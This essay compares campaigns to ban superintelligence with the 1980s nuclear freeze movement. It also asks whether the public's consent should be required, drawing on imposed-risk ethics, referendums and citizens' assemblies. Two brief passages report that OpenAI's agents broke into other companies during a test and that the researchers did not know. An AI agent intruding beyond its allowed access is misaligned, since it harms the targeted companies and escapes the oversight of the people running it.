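In early December, a group called Irreplaceable launched a campaign to halt all frontier AI development, at a cost of at least a million dollars. The Associated Press reports that the campaign is based on the nuclear freeze campaign of the 1980s, which also tried to turn fear of a global catastrophe into policy.

The freeze campaign began in 1980, when Randall Forsberg, an arms control researcher, proposed that the United States and the Soviet Union stop testing, producing and deploying nuclear weapons, provided each could check on the other. Around seven in ten Americans supported the idea in polls. Support fell sharply when pollsters asked people to suppose that the Soviet Union could cheat. This suggests that support for a joint halt with China would also depend on whether voters believed inspectors could detect cheating.

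In June 1982 as many as a million people demonstrated for disarmament in New York. Ten states voted on the freeze that autumn, and only Arizona rejected it. But the results were not binding, because only the federal government can make arms treaties. In May 1983 the House of Representatives passed a freeze resolution by 278 votes to 149, but later that month it voted to fund development of the MX, a new nuclear missile. The Senate rejected the freeze in October.

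The following month, about 100 million Americans watched *The Day After*, a television film about a nuclear attack on Kansas. Surveys before and after the broadcast found little overall change in opinions about defence policy. In 1984 President Reagan, who opposed the freeze, won 49 states against Walter Mondale, who supported it. Many voters who wanted a freeze must have voted for Reagan for other reasons.

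Yet Reagan called for better relations with the Soviet Union in January 1984, and in 1987 he and Mikhail Gorbachev signed a treaty to destroy a whole class of missiles. Historians disagree about how much the protesters contributed. Lawrence Wittner gives them much of the credit, arguing that protests in America and Europe pushed Reagan to negotiate. The political scientist Beth Fischer thinks Reagan changed course because he had become more afraid of nuclear war. One reason for his fear was a NATO exercise in November 1983 that some Soviet officials may have mistaken for preparations for a real attack. Others give most of the credit to Gorbachev, or to the military build-up that the protesters opposed.

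*The Day After* may have mattered through its effect on Reagan, which polls could not detect. He saw it before the broadcast and wrote in his diary that it left him "greatly depressed". If Fischer is right, his reaction was more important than that of the other 100 million viewers. But her explanation is hard to separate from Wittner's, since ABC might not have made or shown such a film if the movement had not made nuclear war a national subject.

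The sociologist David Meyer argued that politicians also weakened the movement by embracing it. They adopted its language and supported a resolution that required little of them, and many of the movement's supporters felt they had won. Campaigners for AI safety could face the same problem if Congress passes a law with "superintelligence" in its title that changes little about how companies work.

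The nuclear freeze campaign had broad support, large crowds and victories at the ballot box, but it never got a freeze. At most, it helped bring about a different kind of arms treaty several years later. The campaign against superintelligence has drawn much smaller crowds so far. It also has to stop private companies from pursuing something that could make them very rich, whereas the freeze campaign asked governments to stop buying weapons.

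### Optimism, fatalism and low salience

People who see no danger from AI have no reason to ask for protection, so complacent optimism can weaken pressure for safety measures. This effect seems modest among the general public, since many of the people most hopeful about AI still want more regulation. Optimism among officials could matter much more. A president who isn't worried about extinction can veto a bill that millions of worried people support, and Trump has said that extinction doesn't concern him.

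Fatalists may want a law as much as anyone but see no point in asking for one. The evidence comes mostly from climate change, where people who think nothing can be done are less likely to support policies or take political action. Nobody seems to have measured whether fatalists about AI are less likely to write letters or vote. The data centre votes suggest that a feeling of powerlessness need not last. Many Americans say they have little control over AI in their lives, but large majorities in these towns voted against data centres when their votes would decide the matter.

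Low salience is the explanation with the strongest evidence. Burstein's review found that opinion has more effect when an issue matters to voters, and hardly anyone chose AI as the most important issue in the midterms. Even among those who expected extinction, few told The Argument that AI was one of their top two issues. The contrast between data centres and superintelligence also fits this explanation. Voters who cared about electricity bills got local bans and a vote in the Senate within a week, while legislation on loss of control is still pending.

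This comparison cannot isolate the effect of salience, though, because a data centre is also nearby, expensive for its neighbours and easy to ban. A statewide vote on superintelligence would be a better test, because it would give people a simple way to act without offering them lower electricity bills. If few people bothered to vote on it, low salience would be the likely reason. If it passed easily and legislators still did nothing, as happened with the freeze in nine states, the main obstacle would be something other than low salience.

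## Should bystanders have a say in whether superintelligence is built?

Many thousands of people have signed the Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence*, which calls for "a prohibition on the development of superintelligence" until scientists broadly agree that developers can build it safely and keep it under control, and until the public strongly supports building it. Both conditions must hold, so the prohibition would remain if most people didn't want superintelligence, even if scientists agreed it was safe.

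Bloomberg's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025) reported the statement's launch on October 22, 2025. The statement has since gathered more than 70,000 signatures, including 5,000 from a petition by the campaign group Ekō. Hardin's *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (2026) names Hinton and Bengio among the first signatories, along with political opponents such as Steve Bannon, a former adviser to Trump, and Susan Rice, who advised Obama on national security. The computer scientist Stuart Russell said it was "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense", only a demand for adequate safety measures. That describes the first condition well enough, but the second would let the public refuse a system that every scientist considered safe. Such a refusal is possible, since Transformer's *Meghan Markle, Steve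 Bannon and Pope's AI advisor call for superintelligence ban* reports that 30% of Americans think nobody should ever develop superhuman AI.

*New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now*, by the blogger TheZvi, recounts the main objections. Dean Ball, the lead writer of the White House's AI Action Plan, thought enforcing the ban worldwide would take a global body with almost unchecked power. He also didn't see how existing research could continue if developers first had to prove that the result would be safe. Max Tegmark, the institute's president, replied that reformers called for an end to child labour before anyone had defined "child" or "labour". Ball answered that restrictions on child labour are far easier to put into practice. Tegmark's reply shows that people can reasonably sign without a plan, but not that a good plan exists.

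*Banning AI Superintelligence Would Be a Historic Mistake* (2025), from the think tank ITIF, dismissed such bans as speculation and described today's AI systems as "powerful tools, not autonomous threats". It was published seven months before OpenAI's agents broke into other companies. A reader of TheZvi's blog asked whether any technology had ever met both conditions, safety and public buy-in. Drug makers must satisfy regulators that a new drug is safe, but the public doesn't vote on it. Public buy-in is therefore the more unusual demand and needs its own argument.

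### The argument from imposed risk

Most people think it is wrong to play Russian roulette with a sleeping stranger, even if the gun doesn't go off. The stranger faced a grave danger that he hadn't chosen and got nothing in return. The philosopher Sven Ove Hansson proposed in 2003 that everyone has a right not to be exposed to risk by others, but that this right is overridden when the exposure is part of a fair system of risk-taking that works to their advantage. A developer who relies on that exception has to show bystanders that the system is fair to them, which seems hard to do if they had no part in setting its terms.

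Another argument, based on democracy, is that what touches all should be decided by all. Vox cites this as an old Roman proverb, and philosophers call it the all-affected principle. In 2007 the political philosopher Robert Goodin pointed out that we can't limit the vote to the people a decision will affect, because who is affected depends on what the voters decide. We would have to include everyone whom any possible outcome might affect, which would give nearly everybody in the world a vote on nearly everything. Since that is unworkable, Goodin considered substitutes, such as making countries compensate the outsiders they harm.

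The principle is easier to apply to superintelligence, because extinction would affect everybody, but compensation would be useless, because nobody would be left to receive it. The printing press also affected nearly everybody, yet as Vox notes, its inventor did not ask for society's permission, and few people think he should have. The case for asking society's permission to build superintelligence therefore rests mainly on the danger.

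### Traffic and dirty air

Societies let people impose some deadly risks without the consent of everyone exposed. About 40,000 people die on American roads each year, out of a population of some 340 million. An American's chance of dying this way is about 1 in 8,500 each year, or roughly 1% over 80 years. That is close to the 1.1% risk of an AI catastrophe that someone would estimate if she were 95% sure the sceptics were right. Yet drivers don't need the consent of each pedestrian they pass, and giving every pedestrian a veto would keep even ambulances off the road.

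So the argument can't require everyone's individual consent. But traffic fits Hansson's exception fairly well. The pedestrian eats food delivered by truck, drivers must usually carry insurance, and she can vote for officials who promise lower speed limits. After each crash, other people are also still alive to learn from it.

Air pollution is a poorer precedent, because few people would defend the way governments allowed it for generations. It kills millions of people a year worldwide, and many of those who breathe the most of it own neither a car nor a factory. Controls also tended to come after disasters. Parliament passed the Clean Air Act in 1956, after a smog killed thousands of Londoners in December 1952. A disaster with superintelligence might leave nobody to pass a law. So if bystanders have a claim, it is to a share in making the rules before anyone takes the risk.

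### Are laypeople competent to decide?

The philosopher Jason Brennan argues that people have a right to competent decisions when the stakes are high, much as a defendant has a right to a jury that considers the evidence. If most voters barely understand AI, a referendum might wrong the people who have to live with the result.

One argument for giving bystanders a say is that a surgeon knows the odds of an operation better than her patient, but the patient decides whether to accept them. Xiyue (2026), in *What an AI Citizens' Assembly Should—and Should Not—Decide*, similarly thinks that ordinary citizens are well suited to judging how much risk a society should bear, but not to diagnosing a technical incident, which requires speed and special knowledge. In an emergency, officials would act within limits citizens had set beforehand, and citizens could later review whether the officials had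 done so.

This division of labour works less well when the experts disagree. The patient can rely on her surgeon's figure, but estimates of the risk from superintelligence differ by a factor of a thousand or more, so voters would have to decide whom to believe, and they could do that only roughly. Brennan's standard applies to developers too, though, and the OpenAI researchers running the test did not know that their agents had broken into another company.

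### Who would lose by a ban?

ITIF's *Sanders-Casar AI Ban Would Sacrifice American Innovation* (2026) argues that more capable AI could speed up medical breakthroughs and lower costs for families. A majority in good health might therefore vote for a delay that people with fatal illnesses would not survive. Many signatories of the statement reply that narrower AI tools can find the cures, but nobody knows how many cures those tools would find, or how soon.

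A better reply is that a patient who demands superintelligence is taking a risk for everyone. Since 2018 American law has let people with life-threatening illnesses seek some drugs that regulators have not yet approved, but those patients take the risk for themselves. The patient who wants superintelligence would still lose just as much from a delay, and voters should know that before they choose one.

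### Foreigners and future people

Voters in one country can't consent for the rest of the world. In 1941 an international tribunal held Canada responsible for fumes from a smelter in British Columbia that had damaged farms in Washington State, and Canada would have been responsible even if every Canadian had approved of the smelter. Likewise, Americans couldn't consent to superintelligence on behalf of Kenyans. But a country can refuse on its own, because forbidding its own companies to build a superintelligence doesn't expose anyone else to one.

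If one country bans superintelligence, another may still build it. In *Superintelligent AI is an extinction risk. We must ban it*, Miotti therefore wants national bans to go with international agreements. He points to a bill that British MP Alex Sobel introduced on September 8, 2026, which would ban superintelligence in Britain and require the government to seek a worldwide ban. In *Could a Global Citizens' Assembly Rebalance the Nationalist AI Arms Race?*, Patel and Wilson (2025) propose an assembly of people from every country.

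In *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI*, Landemore (2026) and Audrey Tang, Taiwan's cyber ambassador, also favour an assembly, independent of both AI labs and national governments. They compare the race to a stag hunt. Every hunter would rather share a stag than eat a hare alone, but he will chase the hare if he doubts that the others will stay at their posts. To prevent similar doubts, a slowdown would need inspectors and a witness that all sides trust. The comparison assumes that the US and China would each rather slow down together than win, but Trump has said he worries about not winning.

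We can't ask future people what they want, but organisers in the Japanese town of Yahaba have asked some residents to discuss local plans as if they were living in 2060. These residents tended to favour more far-sighted plans than other residents did. Someone speaking for people in 2060 can't know whether they would want a superintelligence, but can reasonably assume that they would want to exist and to have the choice of building one, which they will still have if we wait.

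### What would count as buy-in?

The public usually accepts or refuses a risk through an elected legislature, which can bind companies. But Americans chose their new Congress mainly for other reasons, so its vote, or its failure to vote, would show little about whether they accept superintelligence. Legislators may also decide about something different from what people had in mind. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, by Sanders and Casar, defines a superintelligence partly as a system that can "match or exceed" human abilities across a broad range of tasks, while the signatories of the 2025 statement meant one that significantly outperforms all humans at essentially everything.

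A referendum would give bystanders a direct say. In 1978 Austrians voted by 50.5% to 49.5% against starting up a nuclear power station that was already finished, and it never opened. The United States has no national referendums, and votes organised by companies have a poor record. Frazier (2026), in *Earning a Social License for Transformative AI*, notes that Facebook once let users vote on some of its policies, but the effort failed because turnout was low. In the last vote, in 2012, under 1% of users took part, far short of the 30% Facebook required. Frazier would instead have 100 randomly chosen Americans select the documents that set out how AI models should behave, and make federal contracts conditional on using one of them. That would give the public some control over AI's values, but not over whether anyone builds a superintelligence.

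Citizens' assemblies and deliberative polls bring together a small group of people, chosen at random so that they resemble the population. They read briefing papers, question experts and talk in small groups. An assembly then writes recommendations, while a deliberative poll surveys the participants before and after. Several have dealt with AI:

| Deliberation | Participants | Subject |
|---|---|---|
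| EPFL and University of Geneva, Nov. 2025 | 40 | AI in French-speaking Switzerland |
| Stanford, Oct. 2025 | 202 from across the US, 52 from Colorado | Rules for algorithms that make decisions about people |
| Meta and Stanford, two forums | 1,500 from six countries | AI chatbots and agents |

*Citizens' Assembly on artificial intelligence* (EPFL AI Center, 2026) reports that the Swiss assembly produced 20 proposals. *A National Deliberation on AI Policies* (Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab) describes control groups, which matter because the news can also change people's opinions. In *Let the Public Govern AI* (2025), Siu reports that people at Meta's forums were open to many uses of chatbots as long as users were properly informed. Siu helps run the Stanford lab, and Meta sells the products discussed.

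In another deliberative poll with a control group, participants considered whether governments should use AI to help place refugees, run a welfare-to-work programme and decide on parole. They became more supportive overall as they learned about each case. By contrast, the Harvard audience became more alarmed after hearing about extinction for an hour, although one side did most of the talking. No representative group seems to have deliberated on whether anyone should build a superintelligence, so we don't know which way people's views would move.

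The best guide to this question may be South Korea's 2017 decision about nuclear power. The government stopped work on two half-built reactors and promised to accept the verdict of a citizens' panel. The panel's 471 members studied the question for about a month. As undecided members made up their minds, support for finishing the reactors rose from 37% to 60% and support for abandoning them rose from 28% to 40%, and the government finished the reactors.

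Critics doubt that such a panel can speak for people who weren't in it. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI and Democratic Publics* argues for paying more attention to lasting publics than to temporary assemblies. In *How To Give Everyday People A Say In AI Governance*, Landemore proposes including far more people by having chatbots from OpenAI, Google and Meta ask hundreds of millions of users what they want from AI, followed by online discussions and then assemblies and referendums in each country. She admits that the first stage would have limited legitimacy. Users are not representative of humanity, and the companies' own models would be summarising opinions about the companies.

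### What if the public said yes?

Suppose 60% of voters worldwide approved building a superintelligence after a fair debate. Under the 2025 statement, the prohibition would remain until scientists also agreed that it was safe, because a vote can't make a machine less dangerous. The other 40% would face a risk they had voted against, but they would at least have had a say in it, as pedestrians do in the risk from cars.

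Voters' approval would cover only what they had been told. A patient who accepts an operation with a 1% risk of death hasn't accepted one with a 10% risk, so a surgeon who learns of the higher figure has to ask again. People can also approve one project without wanting more like it. Most members of the Korean panel voted to finish the two reactors, but just over half of the panel wanted the country to rely less on nuclear power. Voters can normally reverse a decision at the next election, but they might not be able to reverse a decision to build superintelligence, so developers would need to ask again before each dangerous step.

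Some developers may want the public's approval without giving people a real chance to refuse. Daniel Kokotajlo, who used to work at OpenAI, remembers people there saying, "We need to sell the public on AGI," because otherwise the public might not let them build it. A good test is whether those seeking approval have promised to stop if the public says no. South Korea's government made such a promise, but no leading AI company is known to have made one about superintelligence.

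If a well-informed public agreed to superintelligence being built, campaigners who still demanded a ban would be arguing from the danger and no longer from the lack of consent. Their position would be consistent, since majorities can be wrong about what is safe, but they too would be overruling bystanders.
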